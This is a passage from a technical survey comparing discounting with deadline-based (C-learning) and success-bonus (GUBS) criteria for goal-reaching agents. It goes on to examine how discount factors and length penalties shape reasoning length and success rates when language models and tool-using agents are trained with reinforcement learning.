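V_γ = Σ (1 − γ) × γ^h × Pr(T ≤ h), summed over h = 0, 1, 2, …

This is the random clock from an earlier section, which allows exactly h steps with probability (1 − γ) × γ^h. Under discounting, the agent must use one policy for all these possible limits, whereas with a fixed deadline it can plan for the limit it faces.

A deadline works well for a parcel that has to catch a train, but less well for most other deliveries, because arriving one step late earns nothing and arriving early earns no more than arriving at the last moment. Near the deadline, the agent will also take any gamble that might succeed, since a crash and a late arrival both score zero.

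### Choosing the deadline at run time

The C-learning method of Naderian and colleagues trains one neural network to estimate success probabilities for many deadlines. Let P*(s, a, h) be the best probability of reaching the goal within h steps if the agent takes action a in state s. At the goal, the probability is 1. Anywhere else, it is 0 if h = 0, and otherwise it is

P*(s, a, h) = average over next states s′ of [highest P*(s′, a′, h − 1) over actions a′]

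Naderian and colleagues prove that P* never falls as h rises. They count arrivals within h steps because the probability of arriving in exactly h steps can jump up and down as h increases, which would make it hard to learn. On a chessboard, for example, an agent that moves one square up, down or sideways at each step can go from a dark square to a light one only in an odd number of steps.

A deadline can also make wasteful moves easier to detect. As an earlier section showed, discounting at γ = 0.99 barely penalises a wrong first move that adds two steps. If the goal is five steps away and the deadline h is 5, the right first move gives a success probability of 1 and the wrong one gives 0.

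After training, the user can choose a deadline directly or set a threshold α between 0 and 1. With a threshold, the program

1. finds the highest success probability for any deadline in a given range;
2. picks the shortest deadline that achieves at least α times that probability;
3. takes the best action for that deadline.

For the robot in the office, the highest possible success probability is 0.96. With α = 0.90, the robot needs a success probability of at least 0.864, so the program sets a deadline of three steps and sends it down the stairs. With α = 0.95, the robot needs at least 0.912, so the program sets a deadline of eight steps and sends it through the corridor.

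Because the program repeats this choice in every new state, the threshold doesn't apply to the run as a whole. Suppose a robot has to cross two streets, and can cross each one either in 1 step with a success probability of 0.9 or in 10 steps with certainty. With α = 0.9, it starts out planning one quick crossing and one safe one. If it makes the quick crossing first, it applies the threshold again at the second street and makes another quick crossing. Its overall probability of success is then 0.81, although two safe crossings would have made success certain.

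Naderian and colleagues tested the trade-off on a frozen lake, a 7-by-5 grid with two holes. The agent moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. When allowed 6 steps, the trained agent took the direct path and risked falling in. When allowed 24, it went around the holes, apart from one wrong move in a corner that it soon corrected. The two comparison methods each learned only one route. HER combines discounted learning with a technique that treats whatever state the agent reached as if it had been the goal. GCSL, which imitates past runs that reached a goal, learned the risky route.

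The paper also compares success rates and average path lengths on harder tasks, over five training runs for each method:

| Task | Method | Success rate | Steps in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car with a limited turning angle | C-learning | 86.2% | 16.5 |
| | GCSL | 79.7% | 32.6 |
| | HER | 51.3% | 20.1 |
| Robot arm moving a block | C-learning | 99.3% | 8.5 |
| | HER | 98.3% | 8.9 |
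| Robot hand turning a pen | C-learning | 39.8% | 7.7 |
| | HER | 22.0% | 15.0 |

For the robot arm, the difference in success rate was within the variation between training runs, but C-learning's paths were slightly shorter. In the other two tasks, C-learning succeeded more often and took fewer steps. Failing on hard goals usually lowers a method's average path length, so C-learning's shorter paths in these two tasks, despite its higher success rate, are good evidence of efficiency. But C-learning also selects its training examples in a special way, so the table compares complete methods and doesn't isolate the effect of the deadline.

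### GUBS: a bonus that delay cannot reduce

Freire and Delgado propose a criterion called GUBS, for Goals with Utility-Based Semantics. It gives each run a score of

u(C) + K × 1{success}

where u is a utility that falls as the cost C rises, and K is a constant bonus for reaching the goal. A policy's value is its expected score.

The criterion starts from two preferences about single runs. Any successful run is better than any failed one, regardless of their costs, and a lower-cost success is better than a higher-cost one. Both preferences hold if u always falls as cost rises, u stays between U_min and U_max, and K is greater than U_max − U_min. Even the highest-cost success then scores at least U_min + K, which is more than U_max, the upper limit for a failed run. The preferences apply to runs and not to policies, so the agent may still accept a higher risk of failure in return for a large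 reduction in cost.

Discounting is a special case of GUBS. Let u(C) = γ^C, let every step cost 1, and let costs continue forever after a failure. A success after T steps then scores γ^T + K. A failed run has infinite cost and scores 0. The value of a policy is therefore

V_γ + K × p

At K = 0, this is the discounted payoff. As K grows, the success probability p matters more, and the ranking of any two policies approaches the success-first ranking.

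The table shows the fast and safe routes at γ = 0.95, along with a version of the safe route that takes 2,000 steps:

| K | Fast (0.80, 5 steps) | Safe (0.95, 20 steps) | Very slow (0.95, 2,000 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.619 | 0.341 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 1.419 | 1.291 | 0.950 |
| 2 | 2.219 | 2.241 | 1.900 |
| 5 | 4.619 | 5.091 | 4.750 |

The safe route scores higher than the fast one once K exceeds 1.86. Above K = 4.13, the safe route is better no matter how long it takes, because its bonus alone exceeds the fast route's total score.

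This leads to a guarantee that holds for all problems. Suppose a GUBS agent prefers a policy with success probability p′ to one with a higher success probability p.

1. The preferred policy is worth at most p′ × (1 + K), which it would reach if all its successes were immediate.
2. The rival is worth at least p × K, even if its successes take so long that γ^T is almost zero.
3. The agent can therefore prefer the first policy only if p′ × (1 + K) > p × K, which means p′ / p > K / (K + 1).

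With K = 1, the preferred policy's success probability is more than half of its rival's. With K = 9, it is more than 90% of the rival's, and with K = 99, more than 99%. Freire and Delgado compare a policy that succeeds with probability 0.90 at a cost of 1,000 with one that succeeds with probability 0.89 at a cost of 1. With any K above 89, the agent chooses the first policy, however much it costs.

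Discounting gives no such guarantee because a late success can be worth almost nothing. Under GUBS, an immediate success is worth at most (K + 1)/K times as much as the most distant one, so speed can never make up for a success probability that is lower by more than that factor. When K is 0, there is no limit on how many times more an immediate success can be worth. The lower bound given earlier for a discounted agent, γ^L × p*, shrinks towards zero as the delay L of the most reliable policy grows.

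The guarantee holds only if failed runs keep accumulating cost. If a run can fail and end at low cost, it may score nearly 1. The preferred policy is then worth up to 1 + K × p′, and the guarantee weakens to p′ > p − 1/K. At K = 9, an agent could prefer a policy with no chance of success to one with a 10% chance. A designer can prevent this by assigning infinite cost to every failure, whether or not the run has ended.

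Crispino and colleagues call this kind of guarantee α-strong priority. It means that the preferred policy's probability of success is always at least α times that of any other policy. The success-first criterion provides this guarantee for α = 1. Of the criteria they review that trade success against cost, only GUBS and α-MCMP can provide it for any α above zero. In the airport example, any positive K rules out staying at home, which has no chance of success, and K = 998 is enough to guarantee that the traveller leaves immediately.

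A designer can choose K without knowing the problem by asking what chance of immediate success would be as good as certain success in the very distant future. If that chance is q, then q × (1 + K) = K, so K = q / (1 − q). For q = 0.9, K is 9.

### Crossing the river

Freire and Delgado compared GUBS with discounted costs and a penalty for giving up on their river problem. The river is a grid of 5 by 100 cells with a waterfall at one end and a bridge at the other. The agent starts on one bank near the waterfall and has to reach the opposite bank. Each move costs 1. Moves on land and on the bridge always work, so taking the bridge guarantees reaching the goal, at a total cost of 201. In the water, each move has a probability of 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, depending on the experiment, of failing because the current carries the agent one cell towards the waterfall instead.

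The experiments used GUBS with u(C) = e^(−0.1C), which is γ^C with γ of about 0.905, and 83 values of K from 0 to 30. They also used 72 penalties from 1 to 10,000 and 16 discount factors. At K = 1, the guaranteed success probability is only at least one half, because the bridge always succeeds, but the GUBS agent succeeded with probability above 0.96 in all three currents.

With the two weaker currents, the three criteria offered similar combinations of success probability and average cost. With the strongest, GUBS achieved a lower success probability than the others for the same average cost. Freire and Delgado attribute this to a risk-averse utility function, but the function is risk-seeking. Because γ^C is convex, the agent prefers an uncertain cost to a certain cost with the same average. *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability* (Freire, Delgado and Reis,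 2019) describes the same kind of function as risk-prone.

A more likely explanation is that the utility falls too quickly for such a long journey. At γ = 0.905, it halves about every 7 steps. After 100 steps it is below 0.0001, so further delay makes almost no difference to the agent, but the comparison counts every step equally. When the experimenters used utilities that fell more slowly, down to e^(−0.01C), GUBS offered better combinations. So although K limits how much success the agent gives up, a designer still has to fit the utility function to the length of the task.

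### When cost already paid matters

Under discounting, the time already spent doesn't affect the best action, because it multiplies every option by the same factor. Under GUBS, it multiplies only part of each option's value. Freire and colleagues show that when the agent has already paid C and follows a fixed policy from then on, the value is

γ^C × V_γ + K × p

The first term shrinks as C rises, while the second stays the same.

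With γ = 0.95 and K = 1, the fast route is better than the safe one at the start, by 1.419 to 1.291. If the agent faces the same choice after it has accumulated a cost of 13, the discounted payoffs are worth only 0.51 of their original value, and the safe route is better by 1.125 to 1.118. A GUBS agent therefore becomes more cautious as its reward for speed shrinks, whereas an agent with a deadline becomes more reckless as time runs out. Neither pattern is wrong in itself, but a designer whose customers grow more impatient the longer they wait would not want the one GUBS produces.

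This dependence makes planning harder because the planner has to choose an action for every combination of state and accumulated cost, and that cost can grow without limit. Freire and colleagues solve the problem exactly for utilities of the form γ^C with whole-number costs. They calculate a cost C_max beyond which the best policy no longer changes. Beyond C_max, the agent maximizes the probability of reaching the goal and breaks ties by discounted payoff.

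The calculation compares the success-first policy with every action that would give a higher discounted payoff. If an action raises the discounted payoff by ΔV but lowers the success probability by Δp, it stops being worthwhile when the cost paid reaches

ln(ΔV / (K × Δp)) / ln(1/γ)

C_max is the largest such value over all states and actions. For the two routes, ΔV is 0.278 and Δp is 0.15, which gives about 12.1, in line with the switch between 12 and 13. The algorithm then works backwards from C_max to zero, one unit of cost at a time, and finds the best action in each state.

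The resulting policy can take a lot of memory. In the river problem, a discounting agent needs one action for each of the 500 cells. Freire and Delgado tracked costs up to 1,000, so the GUBS agent could need about 500,000 actions, one for each combination of cell and cost. Freire and colleagues found that approximate policies could save memory with only a small loss in performance. Crispino and colleagues' program plans before each action instead of computing a complete policy in advance. It simulates many possible runs from the current state and picks the action with the highest average GUBS score. The choice is approximate, and they conclude that the method's usefulness depends on the problem and on how much time the agent has to plan.

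## Discounting in the training of language models to reason

A language model that reasons before it answers has a choice much like the robot's. It can answer after a few lines, or write pages of working and check the result. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Each token is a step, and the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

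With γ = 1, the payoff is the model's accuracy, regardless of how many tokens it writes. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) gives this as the reason some models write thousands of tokens. A survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), reports that nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ to 1, and calls a lower γ a largely unexplored way to control length.

### A discount on each token

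A per-token discount factor has to be very close to one because answers are long. For a correct answer of 10,000 tokens to keep 90% of its value, γ must be 0.9^(1/10,000), or about 0.99999. At γ = 0.99, even a correct answer of 1,000 tokens would be worth less than a ten-thousandth of the full reward. At γ = 0.99999, raising accuracy from 0.80 to 0.81 offsets about 1,240 extra tokens.

Ayoub and colleagues discount only part of the reward and only some of the tokens. An answer with K reasoning tokens earns

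γ^K × (1 if correct, 0 if not) + formatting reward

The discount does not apply to the tokens of the final answer or to the formatting reward, which is given for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the right tags. Discounting the whole response lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, because the model sometimes left out tags that the checker needed or dropped zeros from long numbers.

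Discounting can also make training collapse, with the model learning to stop early and forgetting how to reason. To prevent this, Ayoub and colleagues penalize the model according to how much its probabilities differ from those of a reference model. They periodically replace the reference with the current model, so the model can change a lot over the course of training but only a little at a time.

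### Results on mathematics problems

The experiments tested the method on four models released in 2024. The two smaller models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, answered questions from GSM8K (school problems) and MATH (competition problems). The two larger models, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 14B, were trained on a separate collection of problems and then evaluated on four other tests. The table gives accuracy and mean response length for three of the models.

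| Model | Test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, γ < 1 | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, γ < 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| | MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| | MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 | 716 |
| | AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
| | Minerva | 28.5% | 29.9% | 554 | 318 |
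| | Olympiad | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |

Qwen2.5 14B's answers became 14% to 22% shorter. The model's accuracy rose by 9.5 points on AMC 2023 and changed by less than a point on the other three tests.

The results for the smaller models are the most reliable because each figure averages three training runs, each evaluated ten times. The larger gains for Phi-4 come from tests with very few problems. AIME 2025 has 30, so a rise of 5.3 points is fewer than two more correct answers, and the rise on AMC 2023 is about four more correct answers. The loss of 1.2 points on the Olympiad set is also small enough to be chance.

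Some of the reduction in length may only undo a side effect of the training method. Ayoub and colleagues used GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and compares their rewards. The original form of GRPO divides each answer's training signal by the answer's length, so a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens is discouraged a tenth as much per token as one of 100. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that with this form, a small Qwen3 model's wrong answers tended to be longer than its correct ones. An undiscounted model trained this way can therefore write long answers for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

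### Why a tiny discount has any effect

Ayoub and colleagues also trained Qwen3 1.7B, a 2025 model, on GSM8K at several discount factors. Lower factors reliably shortened the answers, but accuracy eventually fell. They attribute the fall to the usual trade-off between speed and success.

The discount was too small to fit that explanation. The largest value of 1 − γ in the sweep was 0.0000005, and the length limit was 1,536 tokens, so even the longest permitted answer lost less than 0.08% of its reward. By the bound from an earlier section, the best policy for such a factor loses less than 0.08 percentage points of accuracy on the training problems. Any larger drop must come from how the program learns or from differences between the training and test problems.

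GRPO's arithmetic suggests how this can happen. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model gives four correct answers to the same question. Their scores are then:

| Length in tokens | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.9999999 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.39 | 1.34 |
| 200 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 300 | −0.49 | −0.45 |
| 400 | −1.30 | −1.34 |

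The discount is 10,000 times smaller in the last column, yet the scores hardly change. When γ is near one, γ^K is about 1 − (1 − γ)K, so the differences in reward and their standard deviation are both proportional to 1 − γ, which cancels when one is divided by the other. This division magnifies very small differences, an effect that *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes for noisy rewards. The two longer answers also get negative scores although they are correct. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) calls this problem unavoidable when most answers in a group are right.

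If the 400-token answer is wrong, correctness affects the scores far more than the discount does. At γ = 0.9999999, each correct answer scores 0.58 and the wrong one scores −1.73. The discount therefore encourages brevity mainly on questions that the model already answers reliably, as a designer would want. But the same parameters produce the answers to every question, so a model that learns to be brief on easy questions can also become briefer on hard ones.

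Programs usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, which restores some of γ's influence. If the constant is 0.0001 and the lengths have a standard deviation of 100 tokens, the scores are 9% of their full size when 1 − γ is 0.0000001 and 33% when it is 0.0000005. In this range, γ mostly sets how strongly training favours short answers. That strength depends little on how many extra tokens a gain in accuracy is worth under the objective, which γ also sets.

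### Does shorter reasoning cost accuracy?

As an earlier section showed, the theorem of Ayoub and colleagues rules out a conflict between accuracy and length only when γ is above a threshold that depends on the problem. They looked for values of γ that avoid this conflict. Among the discount factors whose training accuracy at least matched that of the undiscounted run, they reported the one with the shortest answers. This selection guaranteed matching accuracy on the training problems, but accuracy mostly matched on new problems too, so these models had been writing tokens they didn't need. The test results don't show how many tokens a model can save before it loses accuracy, or whether models that reason for tens of thousands of tokens can save as much.

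Later work suggests that the effect of length on accuracy depends on the difficulty of the question. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) sorted questions by how often three Qwen3 models answered them correctly. On questions with a success rate between 25% and 75%, accuracy was highest for answers close to the usual length of a correct answer to the same question. On easier and harder questions, length made little difference. This pattern alone doesn't show that shortening an answer makes it wrong, since a model that is stuck may also write more. *Balancing the Reasoning Load* (2026) gives more direct evidence because it changed lengths through training. Its method shortened answers to easy problems without reducing accuracy, and lengthened answers to hard ones, where accuracy improved.

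A single γ can't implement both parts of that advice. Changing γ adjusts how strongly brevity is rewarded, but it never rewards an answer for being longer.

### Penalties on length

Most designers who want shorter reasoning subtract a penalty for length. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a common version, in which a wrong answer earns 0 and a correct answer of length l earns 1 − c × l. For short answers this is almost the same as discounting with γ = 1 − c, but the two separate as answers grow. With c = 0.0001:

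| Length of a correct answer | Linear penalty | Discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 tokens | 0 | 0.37 |
| 20,000 tokens | −1.00 | 0.14 |

Beyond 10,000 tokens, the linear penalty makes a correct answer worth less than a wrong one. Discounting never does.

The results are worse if the reward also penalises wrong answers for their length. *To Think or Not to Think* uses such a reward to study the effects of length control. It gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the answer's length as a share of the maximum. Like an undiscounted penalty per step, this can make giving up the best choice on hard questions. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* reports that earlier experiments found training can be more stable when only correct answers are penalised for length, though why this resists collapse remained an open question. Part of the reason may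 be that it avoids the incentive to give up.

*Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025) also gives wrong answers no reward. It measures how many standard deviations a correct answer's length is from the mean for the model's correct answers to the same question, and rewards shorter answers more. A correct answer of 110 tokens to an easy question with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10 therefore gets the same reward as a correct answer of 11,000 tokens to a hard question with a mean of 10,000 and a standard deviation of 1,000. A discount factor of γ = 0.99999 would reduce the first answer's reward by about 0.01% for its 10 extra tokens, and the second's by about 1% for its 1,000 extra tokens. With GRPO, though, discounting makes a similar relative comparison whenever all the answers in a group are correct.

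Arora and Zanette's method has a single setting that controls how strongly it favours brevity. On two open-weight reasoning models, the method substantially reduced the computation needed to produce answers while, they write, "preserving most of the accuracy". This claim is more modest than Ayoub and colleagues'. In *ShorterBetter*, Yi and colleagues (2025) use the length of the shortest correct answer in each group as the target. They report answers 50% to 80% shorter, with accuracy maintained, on two small models distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning model. Those percentages can't be compared directly with the 13% to 43% reductions in Ayoub and colleagues' experiments, because a model that starts out more verbose has more to cut.

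Strong penalties can remove steps that the model needs. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a penalty on the length of the whole answer shortened reasoning by more than 56% on average but lowered accuracy on a set of 500 MATH problems by 3.9%. A fixed penalty for every reasoning step severely reduced performance on AIME, which has harder problems.

One remedy is to reduce the penalty on hard problems. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) multiplies the penalty on correct answers by a power of the model's success rate on the problem. With a power of one, a problem that the model solves a quarter of the time carries a quarter of the penalty. The penalty also applies only to answers that come close to the length limit. *SHAPE* (2026) varies the discount factor instead. It divides the reasoning into segments and lowers the factor from 1 towards a fixed minimum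 as a segment gets longer. This penalizes long segments, but hardly penalizes having many short ones.

### Tokens, turns and tool calls

An agent that uses software works in turns. In each turn it writes some text, calls a tool and reads the result. Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *GEM*, distinguish three units that a training program can treat as one action: a token, a turn or the whole interaction. If the whole interaction is one action, as it usually is when GRPO is applied to agents, there is no delay to discount and γ is in effect 1. Designers who use this method often limit the number of turns instead, which gives the agent a deadline.

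The choice of unit also determines whether the agent is rewarded for using fewer turns or fewer tokens. With 1,000 tokens per turn, a factor of 0.95 per turn discounts an average run about as much as 0.99995 per token. But the agent can reduce a per-turn discount by fitting more reasoning and tool calls into each turn, which doesn't reduce a per-token discount. *Turn-PPO* (2025) favours the turn for a different reason, which is that learning to estimate values in tasks with many turns is harder when every token counts as a step.

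Liu and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model to guess a number from 1 to 50, telling it after each guess whether the hidden number was higher or lower. With lower discount factors, the model made fewer guesses and came to use binary search, which halves the range each time. They give the optimal number of guesses as log₂ 50, or about 5.6, but the exact average for binary search is 4.86, because some guesses are right before the range has shrunk to a single number. In this game, finishing faster doesn't reduce the chance of success. Guessing 1, 2, 3 and so on also succeeds in the end, but takes 25.5 guesses on average, so the discount factor only has to favor the faster of equally reliable strategies.

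Moonshot AI used per-turn discounting to train a product, the research agent described in *Kimi Researcher*. The company gave step i of a successful run of T steps a reward of γ^(T−i) to encourage shorter searches.

Longer tasks show the cost. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, trained three Qwen3.5 models, released in February 2026, to carry out requests across several apps, such as moving one alarm and switching off the others. The agents earned a reward for completing the task and smaller ones for progress, and could take up to 50 turns. Lowering γ from 1 to 0.95 per turn reduced the success rate from 71.5% to 68.5% for the smallest model, from 78.2% to 68.2% for the middle one and from 78.7% to 65.1% for the largest. For the two smaller models, the paper also breaks down the results by difficulty:

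| Model | Tasks | Turns, γ = 1 | Turns, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 | Success, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Easy | 18.4 | 15.5 | 93.3% | 92.6% |
| | Medium | 23.9 | 20.2 | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| | Hard | 33.7 | 29.3 | 20.2% | 17.9% |
| 9B | Easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| | Medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
| | Hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

Ma and colleagues call the 5% loss for each extra turn a "length tax". They say that success on easy tasks hardly changed, which is true of the 4B model but not of the 9B one.

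The exchange rate helps to distinguish a harmful objective from poor training. On hard tasks, the discounted 4B agent saved 4.4 turns, which at γ = 0.95 makes up for a fall in success rate by a factor of up to 1.25. Its success rate fell by a factor of 1.13, so the trade was worthwhile under the discount. The 9B agent saved 7.1 turns, enough to make up for a factor of 1.44, but its success rate fell by a factor of 1.98. By this rough measure, which uses average turn counts and ignores the progress rewards, even its discounted payoff fell. Raising γ would remove the incentive behind the 4B agent's lower success rate, but the 9B agent's larger drop also suggests a fault in training.

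Another experiment by Ma and colleagues supports the idea that brevity learned on easy tasks spreads to hard ones. They discounted rewards only in groups where every attempt at a task had succeeded, and used γ = 1 elsewhere. The 4B model's overall success rate hardly changed, but the rates of the other two models fell by more than four percentage points each. On hard tasks, the 9B model's success rate fell from 19.4% to 15.4%, although the discount applied only to tasks it had just completed in every attempt.
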